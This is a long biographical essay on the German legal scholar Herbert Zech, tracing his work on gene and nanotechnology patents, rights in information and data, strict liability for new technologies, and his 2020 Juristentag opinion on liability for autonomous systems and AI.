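# Herbert Zech's career in law and technology, from Bayreuth and Basel to Berlin

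## Law, biology and the Bayreuth thesis on information (to 2012)

Herbert Zech (born 1974) is a German legal scholar who holds the chair of civil law, technology and IT law at Humboldt University Berlin. The post comes with a directorship at the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies the networked society. His name is likely to come up in reading about liability for artificial intelligence in German law, because in 2020 he wrote the expert opinion on liability for autonomous systems for the Juristentag, the large congress at which German lawyers debate and vote on law reform. Until a few years earlier, he had worked mainly on patents and rights in information.

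His work on AI deals with three forms of liability, meaning the obligation to pay for another person's damage. Under fault-based liability, people pay only if they breached a duty of care. A cyclist who knocks down a pedestrian must pay if he was reading messages, but not if he was riding carefully and had no chance to stop. Strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung* in German) applies to risky activities, even when the person responsible took all due care. Under German law, for example, the keeper of a car generally owes compensation to a pedestrian it injures, even if nobody drove badly. Product liability applies to the producer of a defective product, under rules that the EU has harmonised. If the handle of a new kettle snaps off because of a defect and the water scalds someone, the manufacturer pays.

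### A lawyer who went back to study biology

Zech first studied law, in Erlangen and Munich, and in 2001 passed the second state examination, which qualifies German lawyers to practise and to serve as judges. He took his doctorate at Constance in 2003 with a thesis on the duties and liability of company directors in Germany and Italy. He had therefore written about liability, mostly for financial damage, before he wrote about technology. He also spent a year as an attorney in tax and company law at the Munich office of Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, an international law firm, according to a short biography from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems.

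In 2003 he moved to Kaiserslautern to take a full degree in biology, which ended in a diploma thesis on lichens and mosses. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a research post in the same years at the chair of civil and commercial law under Jürgen Ensthaler.

### Patents on genes and very small machines

Gene patents involve both law and biology, and in 2006 Ensthaler and Zech published an article on them, *Stoffschutz bei Genpatenten*. *Stoffschutz*, or substance protection, means that a patent covers a compound as such, including uses the inventor never thought of. This is valuable for a gene patent because later researchers may find that the same stretch of DNA has a completely different function. The article examined the legal position after Germany passed its statute on biotechnological patents, and the consequences for ordinary chemical patents.

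From 2007 Zech held a fixed-term academic post at Bayreuth, at the chair of Ansgar Ohly, a scholar of intellectual property. There he turned to nanotechnology, first in a 2008 article with his colleague Ralf Uhrich on patents for nanomachines and then alone in *Nanotechnology* (Zech 2009). The field deals with structures smaller than 100 nanometres, about a thousandth the width of a human hair, which have special properties because of their size. Some are machines in a fairly literal sense. F-type ATPase, an enzyme that converts energy in living cells, is a motor of this size, and chemists have built a "nanocar" 3 nanometres long and 4 wide, with rotating wheels. Such objects are both chemical substances and machines, and the enzyme also occurs naturally.

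Genes had already raised the problem of patenting things that exist in nature. The European Patent Convention does not allow patents on discoveries. Describing a natural substance is a discovery, but whoever finds a way to isolate or synthesise it has made an invention, which counts as new if the public had no access to the substance before. The invention must also involve an inventive step, and Zech disagreed with the European Patent Office about what satisfies this requirement. The Office accepts a surprising effect of the substance as sufficient, even if isolating it took no ingenuity. Zech objected that, for a natural nanomachine, this would be like patenting a machine that already existed. He would protect the product only if the isolation or synthesis was itself inventive. Someone who had only found an unexpected effect could still patent the use of the substance for that effect.

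He was more generous to inventors when an invention could count as either a substance or a machine. The classification matters because only a known substance, not a known device, can receive a new patent for a new medical use. In Zech's view, it depends on how the inventor describes the object in the patent application. A chemical formula brings it under the rules for compounds, a description as a device brings it under the rules for machines, and an inventor may use both. He also agreed with the European Patent Office, against Germany's Federal Court of Justice, that a nanoscale version of something can be patented even if an older patent covers a much wider range of sizes, provided the small version has a new effect.

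Zech concluded that existing principles, applied consistently, could handle all of this without amendments to the law. His argument is weakest on incentives. He reasoned that nanotechnology needs patents because, like chemistry and unlike software, it requires heavy investment. This is plausible, but he gave no figures to support it.

The biology degree also shaped his teaching. In July 2009 he spoke in London to a network of European teachers of intellectual property. His slides (Zech 2009, in *Teaching Patent Law*) recommended that a class cover the technology first, then the legal principles, then the legal problems. His own example followed that order, showing a size chart from an ant down to the atoms in silicon before any article of the Convention.

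### The second thesis

German-speaking universities traditionally expect future professors to write a second major thesis after the doctorate. This leads to the habilitation, a qualification that brings a licence to teach named subjects. Zech obtained his at Bayreuth in early 2012, and his licence included technology law as well as civil law and intellectual property. Ohly supervised the thesis, which grew out of a Bayreuth graduate school on intellectual property and the public domain. *Information als Schutzgegenstand* ("Information as an object of protection"), the book of the thesis, runs to almost 500 pages and has been free to read online since 2019 (Zech, 2012).

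The book is about who may exclude others from information. Zech set out to show that fields of law beyond patents and copyright, the answer most lawyers would give, also assign information exclusively to particular people. To do so, he first had to define information.

Zech began outside the law, with the idea of information as the opposite of uncertainty. The less probable a state of affairs was, the more someone learns by finding that it is the case. If the probability is *p*, the information content is *I* = −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. Learning which one of two equally likely states has come about yields 1 bit, and learning which one of 32 yields 5. Engineers can use this measure to build telephone networks, but it leaves out meaning, and a judge could not use it to decide whose information something is. Zech therefore based his test on everyday understanding, so that information can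 be an object of rights if people treat it as a distinct thing in ordinary dealings. He compared this to property law, which cannot give up its concept of a physical thing merely because physicists regard matter and energy as equivalent.

By that test he found three kinds of information, and the difference lies in how one draws the boundary around a piece of it.

- **Semantic information** is meaning. Two sentences that mean the same contain the same semantic information, and only this kind can be true or false.
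- **Syntactic information** is the signs that encode a meaning, such as a text or a data file. It stays the same on paper or on a disk and survives conversion from one code to another. The signs may also mean nothing at all.
- **Structural information** is the form of a physical object. It cannot leave that object, so two copies of a novel contain the same text while each has a structure of its own.

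The scheme adapts an idea of the American legal scholars Yochai Benkler and Lawrence Lessig, who divided communication networks into content, code and physical layers. Structural information can carry syntactic information, which can carry semantic information, though neither has to.

A gene in a crop plant illustrates how Zech distinguished structural, syntactic and semantic information. Inside the plant, the gene is a stretch of DNA, a molecule with a certain form, which Zech classed as structural information only. He was wary of calling it a "code" because he used that word for a rule made by a mind, and no mind made this one. When a laboratory sequences the DNA, it produces a string of letters standing for the base pairs. This string is syntactic information, which can be sent by e-mail and can outlast the plant. If a researcher then works out that the gene protects the plant against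 a fungus, that finding is semantic information, and it is the same whether stated in German or in English.

Different people may have rights at each level. The farmer who owns the plant owns its structure and can stop others from taking or destroying it. On Zech's view, that is all the farmer's ownership covers, so the farmer cannot control copying of the structure and has no claim to the sequence. A technical teaching based on the finding may belong to an inventor under patent law. The scheme is most useful for questions such as "Who owns the genetic information?", which have no single answer until the questioner says which kind of information is meant.

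### Exclusive rights outside intellectual property

Personality rights, one of his main cases, assign statements about a person to that person because of what the statements mean. In a portrait photograph, two people hold exclusive rights at different levels. The photographer's copyright covers the picture as an arrangement of signs, while the recognisable sitter has a say over its publication because the picture is also a statement about the sitter.

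Trade secret law, by contrast, protects a company's recipe or production method because the company actually keeps it secret. The recipe or method need not be patentable.

A third case came from criminal law. Section 303a of the German criminal code punishes people who unlawfully delete or alter data, which presupposes that someone has the right to decide what happens to the data. Lawyers had proposed that this right belongs to the owner of the disk or to the person whom the data concern. Zech assigned it to whoever stored the data. On his view, if a firm saves its files on a rented server, the section protects the firm rather than the server's owner.

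Some German courts had leaned towards letting owners of buildings control photographs of them. Zech rejected this for the same reason that he denied the farmer rights to the gene sequence. In his view, owning a thing does not include the right to copy its structure, which is what a photograph does, and the owner can still use a house while others look at pictures of it.

How strongly these cases support the claim depends on how much exclusivity one requires. The owner of a patent can sell it and enforce it against everybody. Trade secret law gives little protection once the secret is out, and section 303a protects data from destruction without giving anyone a monopoly on their use. Zech therefore treated each right as a bundle of powers over access, use and integrity, and ranked legal positions from fully transferable rights down to mere defences against interference. The claim holds up well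 in that graded form. Zech did not say that German law already recognised a general property right in information, and that conclusion would be too strong.

### Objections and new rights

Other scholars, including Jean Nicolas Druey in Switzerland and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger in Austria, had doubted that the law should treat information as an object. Alexander Peukert, whose study of how private law assigns goods was one of Zech's main foundations, had warned against organising private law too closely around objects. Zech replied that he was sorting existing rights, not deducing new ones from a definition.

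That answers much of the worry, but his everyday test is partly circular for personal data and images of persons. He wanted to start from goods that people recognise before the law applies to them, yet he conceded that the law has itself shaped how people think about these two.

The reply also fits the final chapter less well, because there he did consider new rights, for reasons rooted in the history of technology. Writing, printing and computing each made copying easier and made information less dependent on the object that carried it. Photography and sound recording also made it less dependent on a human author, since a machine can turn a scene or a noise into signs without anyone composing them. German civil law developed around persons and physical things, and classical intellectual property around creations of the mind, but a long series of sensor readings is none of these.

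Zech found a partial model in the right of record producers. A producer who records birdsong has composed nothing but still has a legal right in the recording. Zech called this first conversion of a structure into signs "encoding", and he asked whether the law should protect encoding more generally. He sketched a narrow right that would require novelty and protect only against copying. In Basel he returned to the subject of rights in data.

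The book contains little about liability. Tort claims over faulty information products take up about a page, in a chapter on whether software and data count as physical things.

### Reception

Thomas Dreier, a German scholar of information law, recommended the book in *Editors' Pick* (2013), by Dreier, Guibault and colleagues, the first instalment of a column by the editors of the online law journal JIPITEC. He placed Zech in a line of earlier writers, above all Andreas Wiebe, from whom Zech had openly borrowed his title, and saw the book's broader scope as its advance. He called its survey of the German debate excellent. He concluded that even in continental Europe, rights in information look more like a bundle of separate rights against other people than a single property right in an object.

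Dreier's reading was friendly. The column exists to recommend books, and Zech had built on Dreier's work, among others'. His one reservation was that a study of exclusive rights deals only indirectly with information as something people communicate to one another.

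## Basel, rights in data and the turn to liability (2012 to 2019)

In April 2012, shortly after his habilitation, Zech became associate professor of private law at the University of Basel, with a focus on life sciences law. He became full professor of life sciences law and intellectual property law in 2015 and was dean of research from 2014 to 2018, according to Explainable Intelligent Systems.

Life sciences law covers technologies that work with living things, such as medicines, genetic tests and genetically modified crops. It spans several legal subjects. A company that develops a new modified seed may want a patent, needs a permit before anyone sows the seed outdoors, and may have to pay if the seed damages a neighbour's harvest. Zech had worked on the patent side for years. In Basel he also wrote about rights in data and, increasingly, about liability for harm caused by new technologies.

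### A right for whoever produces data

A modern combine harvester records the yield and moisture of every strip of a field. The farmer owns the machine, the manufacturer may receive the readings, and a seed company may want to buy them. None of the three owns the readings under German law, because the readings are neither physical things nor creations of a human mind. ABIDA's *Gutachten Datenrechte*, a legal survey from a German research project on big data, covers the partial protection available through tort claims, contracts and database rights, which depend on a substantial investment.

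Thomas Hoeren, a German scholar of information law, proposed to close the gap by applying the rules on ownership of things to data by analogy. Zech looked to intellectual property instead. In his thesis he had asked whether the law should protect representing part of the world in signs. In 2015 he developed this into the idea of a data producer's right, which he presented only as "considerations".

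Identifying the producer was difficult. Zech considered the person who encodes or stores the data, the person economically responsible for generating them, and a person who registers them. These could be different people. If the harvester sends its readings straight to the manufacturer's server, the manufacturer stores them, but the farmer has paid for the machine and decides when it runs. A test of economic responsibility would therefore favour the farmer, while a registration rule would favour whoever registered first.

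The right would cover only syntactic information, meaning the signs themselves rather than their content. A competitor who copied the harvester's file would infringe it, but anyone could measure the same field independently or pass on the fact that its northern edge was dry. Zech kept to this category in a 2018 article on Swiss law, in which he and two co-authors defined data as machine-readable coded information. The limit works well for things that others can measure again, but less well for the temperature inside an engine during one particular flight, because whoever controls the only recording also controls access to the fact.

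In January 2017 the European Commission suggested a data producer's right for non-personal data generated by machines. The right would belong to the machine's owner or long-term user, who is similar to Zech's economically responsible producer. Zech wrote in English about the legal framework for a European data economy in 2016 and discussed the Commission's plan in a separate article in 2017. His 2015 idea does not imply that he endorsed the Commission's version.

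Many scholars opposed any such right, as did the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. Exclusive rights usually reward people for making something they would otherwise not make, but harvesters record data anyway because they need the data to run. Several people can also use the same data at once without interfering with each other, so exclusivity would restrict use with no obvious benefit. These objections are strong. The farmer's problem is usually getting the readings from the manufacturer, and a right to exclude others does not solve it unless it includes a claim to a copy. The EU's later Data Act does not assign ownership of non-personal data to anyone, as *50 questions on Active Assisted Living technologies. Global edition* (2024), a guide for users of assistive devices, explains.

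### Strict liability for what is new

Zech began working on liability for technology before he reached Basel. *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien* ("Strict liability and new technologies") (Zech, 2013) is an article based on his habilitation lecture at Bayreuth. It starts from patent law, which gives the benefit of a new technology to the inventor, whereas no general rule decides who bears the risks.

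German lawmakers had introduced strict liability one technology at a time. The older statutes, on railways, cars and aircraft, covered known dangers. After the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, a later statute made drug makers liable even for harmful effects that nobody could have discovered at the time of sale. The 1990 statute on genetic engineering also covers such development risks. Ordinary product liability excludes them, and in 2013 only Finland and Luxembourg had used the option under EU law to include them in full.

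A victim of a completely new technology would therefore have to wait for a statute, which the legislature can write only once it knows about the danger. Courts react faster by setting duties of care, but they cannot prescribe precautions against undiscovered dangers. Zech also warned against setting duties that nobody could meet, because the people at risk could then obtain an injunction that would in effect ban a useful technology.

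He proposed a general rule for the interval. If a novel technology injured someone or damaged property, its economic user would have to pay, even without fault, until 20 years after the technology first became known to the public. The period matches the maximum term of a patent, so that the periods of profit and risk would roughly coincide, but the rule would apply whether or not the technology was patented. The economic user could be a company that applies the technology or one that licenses it to others. Zech exempted those who only develop the technology, because otherwise scientists would be liable for their research. He also exempted consumers, because they gain little from the novelty and have little control over the risk.

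Some economists had rejected liability for undiscoverable risks because people cannot adjust their behaviour to a danger they do not know about. Zech answered that companies can respond to novelty itself. A company that uses a barely tested material knows that it knows little about it, so it can wait, investigate or take extra care. This is a good answer to the claim that liability would have no effect, but it does not show that companies would choose the right amount of caution. Zech accepted that they could not calculate that amount reliably.

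Another objection was that competition might eliminate an innovator's profits and leave only the liability. He again relied on patents, which keep imitators away. He acknowledged that they do not stop rivals from selling a different product that does the same job, so a company could still bear the risk without earning the profits. He also conceded that insurers would find such risks hard to cover and suggested caps on the amount payable, although his draft rule contains none.

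His examples were nanoscale silver in textiles and food, underground carbon dioxide storage, and the electronic cigarette, not robots or computer programs. The e-cigarette patent application was published in early 2006, so his special liability, counted from that date, would have ended in early 2026. This also shows the rule's main weakness, which is that some harm takes decades to appear. Zech left long-term damage to later legislation to keep the time limit clear. Victims would also still have to prove causation, which is often hardest when a technology is new.

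Zech published two shorter works between this article and his work on robots. In 2014 he wrote about opportunities and risks in life sciences law. He also defines technology law in these terms, as the law that steers technology by influencing both. In 2016 he wrote about liability rules for emerging risks in the yearbook of the Swiss society for liability and insurance law. Zech (2020) cites this paper together with the 2013 article on how liability can steer risk. His publications and their footnotes suggest that he came to AI liability by way of new technologies in general, but this is an inference, not his own account.

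### Robots that follow rules and robots that change them

Zech's work on robots grew out of a debate in his own faculty at Basel, which held two events on robots and responsibility in 2016. The talks led to *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (2016), edited by Sabine Gless and Kurt Seelmann, for which Zech wrote a chapter of about 40 pages on civil liability for the use of robots. He defined a robot as a machine that combines sensors, computer control and moving parts. The combination matters for liability because it means a software error can physically injure someone.

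He distinguished two kinds of risk. **Automation risk** comes from machines, such as robotic lawnmowers, that carry out complicated tasks without human help but follow fixed rules. A mower may have a software error, get through a gap in the hedge onto the pavement, or act on false data from another device. Zech called these the risks of complexity, mobility and networking. In normal operation, however, people can predict what the mower will do.

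**Autonomy risk** comes from machines that change the rules behind their own behaviour. A care robot that taught itself a new way to lift patients would be an example, since neither its manufacturer nor the nursing home could know in advance what it would learn. A satnav that suggests another route around a traffic jam is autonomous only to a small degree, because its method of calculating routes stays the same. In 2016, manufacturers usually collected data centrally, and people checked any change in behaviour before sending it out as an update. Zech expected truly autonomous robots to spread only in the following two decades.

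Zech's test for automation is easy to apply to extreme cases and harder to apply to those in between. A driving system may learn from millions of examples at the factory and stop learning before the car is sold. Its rules no longer change, which points to automation under the test. But no engineer wrote those rules, and it may be difficult to predict how the system will behave on an unfamiliar road.

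The distinction strongly affected his reading of German law. Selling an automated robot is normally lawful, and if self-driving cars reduce accidents, the law should view them more favourably than ordinary ones. The manufacturer must watch how its products perform and supply necessary software updates. A business that uses the robot must maintain it and train its staff, and a private user may have to install the updates. If everyone has done this and a robotic mower still injures a passer-by, nobody has to pay unless the product was defective or a special statute applies, as it does for cars.

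Zech reached nearly the opposite result for autonomous robots. Given what people knew in 2016, he considered it generally a breach of duty to sell or use one in public, because nobody could assess or control what it would do. He saw good arguments for treating the autonomy itself as a design defect. He also thought the manufacturer could not rely on the defence for development risks, because it knew it was selling a machine with unpredictable behaviour, even if it could not have foreseen the particular accident. He allowed exceptions for robots in closed spaces or under expert supervision, and for properly secured tests.

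On Zech's reading, existing law therefore already protects people from autonomous robots, because it makes deploying them negligent. A gap in that protection appears when a legislature permits the robots. Zech thought that state safety rules should also determine what counts as due care between private parties, though the liability scholar Gerhard Wagner disagreed. A company that followed the new rules would then no longer be at fault, and the injured person would need another basis for a claim.

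Zech looked for one in older rules on employees, children and animals. Employers and parents can escape liability by showing that they took proper care, which users of a permitted robot could usually show too. The rule on pets is more promising, because keepers are liable without fault and animals, like robots, are unpredictable. But a dog's owner can train the dog and hold the lead, while a private user of an autonomous robot can do little more than decide whether to switch it on. The manufacturer has more control, because it can limit what the robot is able to learn. This difference is a convincing reason to reject the analogy, and it made control over a risk central to deciding who should pay.

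### Three tentative options

Zech suggested that, for a transitional period, manufacturers should be required to allow changes in a robot's behaviour only through updates that people had checked. This would have made the existing practice a legal requirement. It would also have removed much of the benefit of autonomy, since a robot that must wait for an update cannot adapt to an unexpected situation by itself.

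If lawmakers wanted robots everywhere, they could choose among three ways of distributing the remaining risk:

| Option | Model | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of manufacturers | Liability for genetically modified products | Encourages manufacturers to develop safer robots | Incalculable risks may keep useful robots off the market |
| Strict liability of operators, with compulsory insurance | Liability of car keepers | Encourages careful use, and the model has worked for cars | Gives manufacturers no direct reason to improve the technology |
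| Accident insurance in place of liability | State accident insurance | Spreads the cost across society | Encourages neither safer design nor careful use |

In the first option, Zech carried over his earlier work. The statute on genetic engineering makes the producer pay even for development risks, and he noted that his 2013 proposal for new technologies would lead to a similar result. He nevertheless leaned towards the second option. He argued that demand for safe robots could encourage manufacturers to improve them, and that insurers could charge more for dangerous ones. This works only if buyers and insurers can tell which robots are dangerous, which is doubtful for a technology whose risks he himself described as hard to assess.

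He considered accident insurance inferior, but added that the insurer could restore some of the incentive by recovering money from those responsible. In a footnote he cited Wagner's view that insurance has advantages when damage has many causes, as it often will with networked robots. Zech gave this point more weight later, in Berlin. He briefly considered making robots liable and saw little use in it. A separate legal entity for each robot would need capital and human representatives, which is too much to expect of someone who wants a robot for housework.

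In their introduction, Gless and Seelmann summarised Zech as holding that, apart from self-driving vehicles, no new strict liability was needed for the time being. In his own conclusion, however, Zech stated that no such liability existed, called for clearer duties of care, and left the choice among the three options open. In the preceding chapter, Ruth Janal preferred liability without fault to additional duties of supervision, arguing that people use intelligent agents so that they do not have to supervise them, and that most could not follow what the agents do.

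### From robots to AI

In 2019, the year he moved to Berlin, Zech published two papers that extended this work to AI. One was in German, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Haftungsfragen* (artificial intelligence and questions of liability). The other, in English, dealt with liability for autonomous systems and the specific risks of modern information technology. Neither title mentions robots, and the wider subject includes software without moving parts, such as a program that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine.

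An official report on liability for autonomous systems, published in April 2019, covered fault-based, strict and product liability (Justiz NRW 2019). Marietta Auer (2019) quoted the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner's description of autonomy risk as the product of self-learning algorithms whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle. Zech had used almost the same words in his 2016 robot chapter, although the similarity alone does not prove that Teubner took them from him. Teubner wanted to give software agents a limited legal status to prevent gaps in responsibility, but Auer argued that this was neither necessary nor suitable. Zech's position in 2016 had been closer to hers, as he considered whether manufacturers, operators or insurers should pay.

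## Berlin and the expert opinion on autonomous systems (2019 to 2022)

In April 2019 Zech took up his chair at Humboldt University Berlin. He is also a member of the university's computer science institute. His main work over the next few years was an expert opinion for the Juristentag.

The Deutscher Juristentag (2025) describes itself as the largest congress on legal policy in Europe. It meets every two years in a different city, and each of its sections works on one question. An expert publishes a long written opinion in advance, several speakers give their own views at the congress, and the section then debates and votes on non-binding recommendations. For the business law section in 2022, the Deutscher Juristentag (2022) scheduled an hour and a quarter of speeches and almost nine hours of debate and voting.

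The civil law section asked whether rules on responsibility and liability for the decisions of digital autonomous systems were advisable. Zech's 112-page answer appeared in 2020 in the volume of opinions by Zech, Steinmeyer and colleagues. The congress was planned for Hamburg that year, but because of the Covid-19 pandemic it met in Bonn from 21 to 23 September 2022. Zech wrote a supplement for the later date, which Wagner (2023) cites for its discussion of a draft law that the European Parliament had proposed in the meantime.

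Zech disagreed with the official view in Germany that the law needed no general rule of strict liability for autonomous systems. The Arbeitsgruppe Digitaler Neustart, a working group of the German states, had taken this view in its April 2019 report. Two months later, in a resolution of the Justizministerkonferenz (2019), the state justice ministers agreed for the areas the group had studied, subject to certain conditions.

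### Tools that learn, move and exchange data

Zech first had to decide whether the law should treat autonomous systems as tools or as actors in their own right. In *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, a short paper from 2020, he treated them as tools. He wrote that they were becoming more complex and powerful, but that the law could still assess and shape how people used them.

Gunther Teubner had argued in 2018 for giving software agents a limited legal status. If software makes a decision that no human planned, nobody may have breached a duty, and the victim gets nothing. Teubner therefore wanted the law to treat the software agent's own decision as wrongful and make whoever deployed it liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. Zech also saw that fault-based liability could leave victims without compensation, but he proposed strict liability, which requires no wrongdoing by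 a person or a machine. Strict liability is simpler because a court does not have to work out what a careful machine would have done. It also goes further, since somebody has to pay even if the machine performed better than any human could have.

In *Risiken digitaler Systeme*, a longer version of the opinion's technical chapter, Zech (2020) warned that the term "artificial intelligence" could lead people to equate computers with human minds, and he mostly used "digital systems" instead. Each sign in a conventional program has a definite meaning or function, but an artificial neural network has no such clear layer of signs while it is processing information, only structure and meaning. In the terms of Zech's 2012 thesis, the syntactic level is missing. This is one reason people may struggle to explain afterwards what such a network has learned.

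According to Zech, three developments had made digital systems more useful and sometimes riskier. The first was learning ability, which means a programmer no longer has to know every state a system may enter. The second was robotics, since a robot can injure someone without a human acting in between. The third was connectivity, because machines now act on data from other machines. In 2016 Zech had treated connectivity as one of the risks of ordinary automation, but in Berlin he gave it the same weight as learning.

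These developments also change who controls a risk. In *Liability for AI*, Zech (2021) explained that risk control depends on causing the risk, knowing about it and being able to act differently. The driver of an ordinary car has a good deal of control. In a self-driving car, the driver becomes a passenger and most of the control passes to the manufacturer. If the car can learn, some control passes from the programmer to whoever trains the system, which could be the manufacturer, the company that runs the cars or a separate firm.

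Zech therefore distinguished operators, who run a system and have some control over its risk, from people who merely use it. For example, a company with a fleet of self-driving taxis is an operator with expert knowledge, while its passengers have very little influence over the risk.

### The limits of fault and product liability

Under fault-based liability, a court decides after the accident how careful the defendant should have been, and weighs the benefits of the activity against its risks. Zech doubted that judges could do this well for a new technology, because they know less about it than the people who develop it. They also judge with hindsight, which tends to make an accident look more predictable than it was. A company about to launch a product therefore cannot be sure what the law requires.

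Even if courts set the right standard, victims would bear the loss whenever everyone had met it. This can be sensible if victims can protect themselves, because it gives them a reason to do so. But pedestrians know little about how a new kind of robot behaves, and they cannot avoid machines that are everywhere. Zech thought fault-based liability may have promoted technology at victims' expense in the early industrial period. He considered this unacceptable today and expected it to turn people against new technology.

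Courts could raise the duties of care so far that hardly anyone would meet them, which would in effect be strict liability. Zech objected that the legislature should decide whether to introduce it, and that companies would face years of uncertainty while the case law developed.

Zech regarded product liability as fault-based in practice, although it looks stricter. The victim does not have to prove that the producer was careless but must still prove a defect, which usually means the producer failed to make the product as safe as it should have been. Product liability also generally excluded development risks, as it had in 2013.

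In 2023 the Arbeitsgruppe Digitaler Neustart published a detailed summary of Zech's opinion, along with its own criticisms. According to the summary, Zech thought victims could hardly ever prove that the manufacturer had made a training error if the system had kept learning after it was sold. He still thought a learning system could be defective, for example if the programmer let it keep learning on the market without safeguards. This seems narrower than his position in 2016, when he saw good arguments for treating autonomy itself as a design defect.

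### How strict liability changes the calculation

Strict liability affects whether a company engages in a risky activity at all, and on what scale. Suppose that a company makes three million deliveries a year by robot and earns €200,000 from them. Even with all due care, one delivery in a million injures somebody, at an average cost of €100,000. Zech defined risk as the size of the damage multiplied by its probability, so the expected damage per year is

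3,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × €100,000 = €300,000.

Under fault-based liability, a careful company pays nothing for the damage its delivery robots cause, so it keeps them running even though they do more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would lose €100,000 a year and would have to stop, make fewer deliveries or develop safer robots. The state does not need to know these figures, because strict liability gives the company a reason to find them out. Zech thought this was the main advantage of strict liability for new technologies.

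Liability works only if the company can pay. A business could put its robots into a subsidiary with almost no capital and let it go bankrupt after a serious accident. Zech proposed requiring companies to carry insurance or prove that they had funds available, as German law already does for some environmental and genetic engineering risks.

Zech answered the common fear that strict liability would deter innovation by pointing out that it does not prohibit anything. A regulator who knows too little about a technology may have to ban it, whereas a company facing strict liability can go ahead if it expects the benefits to exceed the damage. He also wanted clear conditions and a maximum amount of liability, so that the risk would be insurable. The maximum somewhat weakens his argument, because any damage above it falls on the victim again and the company no longer takes the full damage into account.

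He also returned to the objection that nobody can respond to an undiscoverable danger. In 2013 he had answered that companies can respond to novelty itself. He now added that risks can be more or less knowable, so a company that can see some chance of harm should have to weigh it. The company will not, however, have figures as neat as those in the delivery example.

The Arbeitsgruppe Digitaler Neustart had a more basic objection. German law reserves strict liability for special dangers, where damage is particularly likely or severe. The group argued that learning, connectivity and opacity mainly make it difficult to find out who caused an accident, and that easier rules of proof would solve this. It added that autonomous systems may make fewer serious mistakes than people. Easier rules of proof would help victims who would win their case if they had better evidence, but not the people injured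 by the delivery robots, because the company took all due care and there is no breach to prove.

### Producers before operators

In 2016 Zech had leaned towards strict liability for operators, modelled on that of car keepers. In Berlin he placed liability primarily on producers. The opinion also proposed strict liability for professional operators, but only for businesses whose main activity is running digital systems. The rule would apply to systems that directly control hardware and that learn, exchange data, or both. It would therefore not cover a program that only recommends a dose of medicine to a doctor.

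As in 2013, consumers would be exempt because they have little control, even over a machine they own. In his 2021 article, Zech explained that he no longer relied on the car model because the liability of car keepers mainly spreads the cost of accidents and does little to prevent them. He also thought that compulsory insurance for every owner might become hard to organise because there would be so many digital systems.

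This led him to criticise the European Parliament's draft of October 2020. The draft made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, including "backend operators", who define a system's features and continuously provide data and support. It exempted backend operators already covered by the product liability directive. Zech pointed out that, on one reading, this would exempt producers, who often have the most control.

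The Arbeitsgruppe Digitaler Neustart disagreed that producers have this much control. It argued that the buyer decides where, when and how often to use a machine, and benefits from it every day, while the manufacturer earns money from a single sale. The argument is persuasive for a robotic lawnmower that never changes after it is sold, but less so for a car whose manufacturer keeps changing the software. The group accepted that extending product liability for as long as the manufacturer has influence might be justified in such a case, but it still required a defect.

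In 2021 Zech returned to the parallel he had drawn in 2013 between liability for a technology's risks and patent protection for its benefits. The Parliament's draft defined a frontend operator as someone who has some control over a system's risk and also benefits from its operation. Zech questioned whether the benefit should be a separate condition. He wrote that anyone in full control of a risk will almost certainly benefit at least indirectly, and that patent law helps to ensure this for new technologies.

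He extended the parallel to data suppliers. Lawyers, including Zech in Basel, had discussed rights in data at length but had not thoroughly examined the liability of data suppliers or whether the law should limit it. The parallel leaves that question open. Data suppliers have no general exclusive right comparable to a patent, which is a reason to limit their liability, but they may be the only people who could have prevented a particular accident.

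### An accident caused by faulty data

Zech used faulty data from other vehicles or platforms as an example of a cause that victims would find hard to trace. A self-driving taxi could hit a cyclist at a junction, for instance, because another vehicle or a traffic platform wrongly reported that the road was clear.

Under fault-based liability, the cyclist must prove that somebody injured her by breaching a duty. The manufacturer has tested the taxi properly and the taxi company has maintained it. Whoever sent the faulty data may have been careless, but the taxi received data from many sources and she cannot identify which one was responsible. A court could help her by presuming that the manufacturer or the taxi company was at fault, but if both can show that they took proper care, she still receives nothing.

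Under strict liability, she has to show only that the taxi injured her, and its manufacturer or operator pays. German law already gives her a similar claim in this case. The keeper of a car is strictly liable whether a person or an AI system drives it, as the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag's *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/Haftung beim autonomen Fahren* (2023) confirmed. She would have more difficulty if the machine were a delivery robot that no special statute covered.

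But compensating the cyclist does not make the sender of the data more careful. The taxi company and its insurer pay for the sender's mistake, and premiums may rise until the service becomes too expensive, while the sender loses nothing. In Zech's view, lawmakers then had to consider going beyond strict liability.

Zech suggested AI accident insurance, modelled on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. An injured person would have to show only that a type of system covered by the scheme had caused the injury, and the insurer would pay them directly. Manufacturers and professional operators would finance the scheme and would no longer be liable. Their contributions could depend on the risk class of their systems and rise after certain kinds of misconduct. A public body could run the scheme, issue safety rules and collect information about accidents.

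Without liability, companies might become careless. Zech answered, as he had in 2016, that the insurer could recover money from those responsible. He added that an insurer would be a more equal opponent for a technology company than an injured cyclist is. The insurer can recover money if the faulty message can be traced, and Zech noted that transparency obligations could help with proof. If the message cannot be traced, the insurer is no better off than the cyclist, and only the contributions can encourage care. They would encourage the sender to be careful only if the sender had to pay them. A traffic platform might count as a professional operator, but a firm that only sold data might not.

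Zech wanted to introduce the changes in stages, but gave no dates. In the short term, courts should adapt duties of care and rules of proof to the new systems. In the medium term, the legislature should consider strict liability for clearly defined systems. For the long term, when digital systems might have become inescapable, he suggested discussing AI accident insurance.

### The vote in Bonn

About 1,500 people attended the congress, according to Koster (2022). The proceedings of the Deutscher Juristentag list three speakers in the civil law section: Renata Jungo Brüngger, a board member of the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, and the law professors Ina Ebert and Thomas Riehm. The section voted in favor of strict liability for both producers and operators. The table compares the section's main resolutions with Zech's proposals.

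| Subject | Zech | Juristentag |
|---|---|---|
| Proof against manufacturers | Courts could reverse the burden of proof, but this would not be enough | Courts should presume a defect once a system has caused damage, and causation once a defect is established; the manufacturer can rebut both |
| Strict liability of producers | For learning or connected systems that directly control hardware | Even without a defect, through separate rules for particular systems |
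| Strict liability of operators | Only for businesses that mainly run digital systems | For businesses and consumers, if the danger is similar to that of cars or aircraft |
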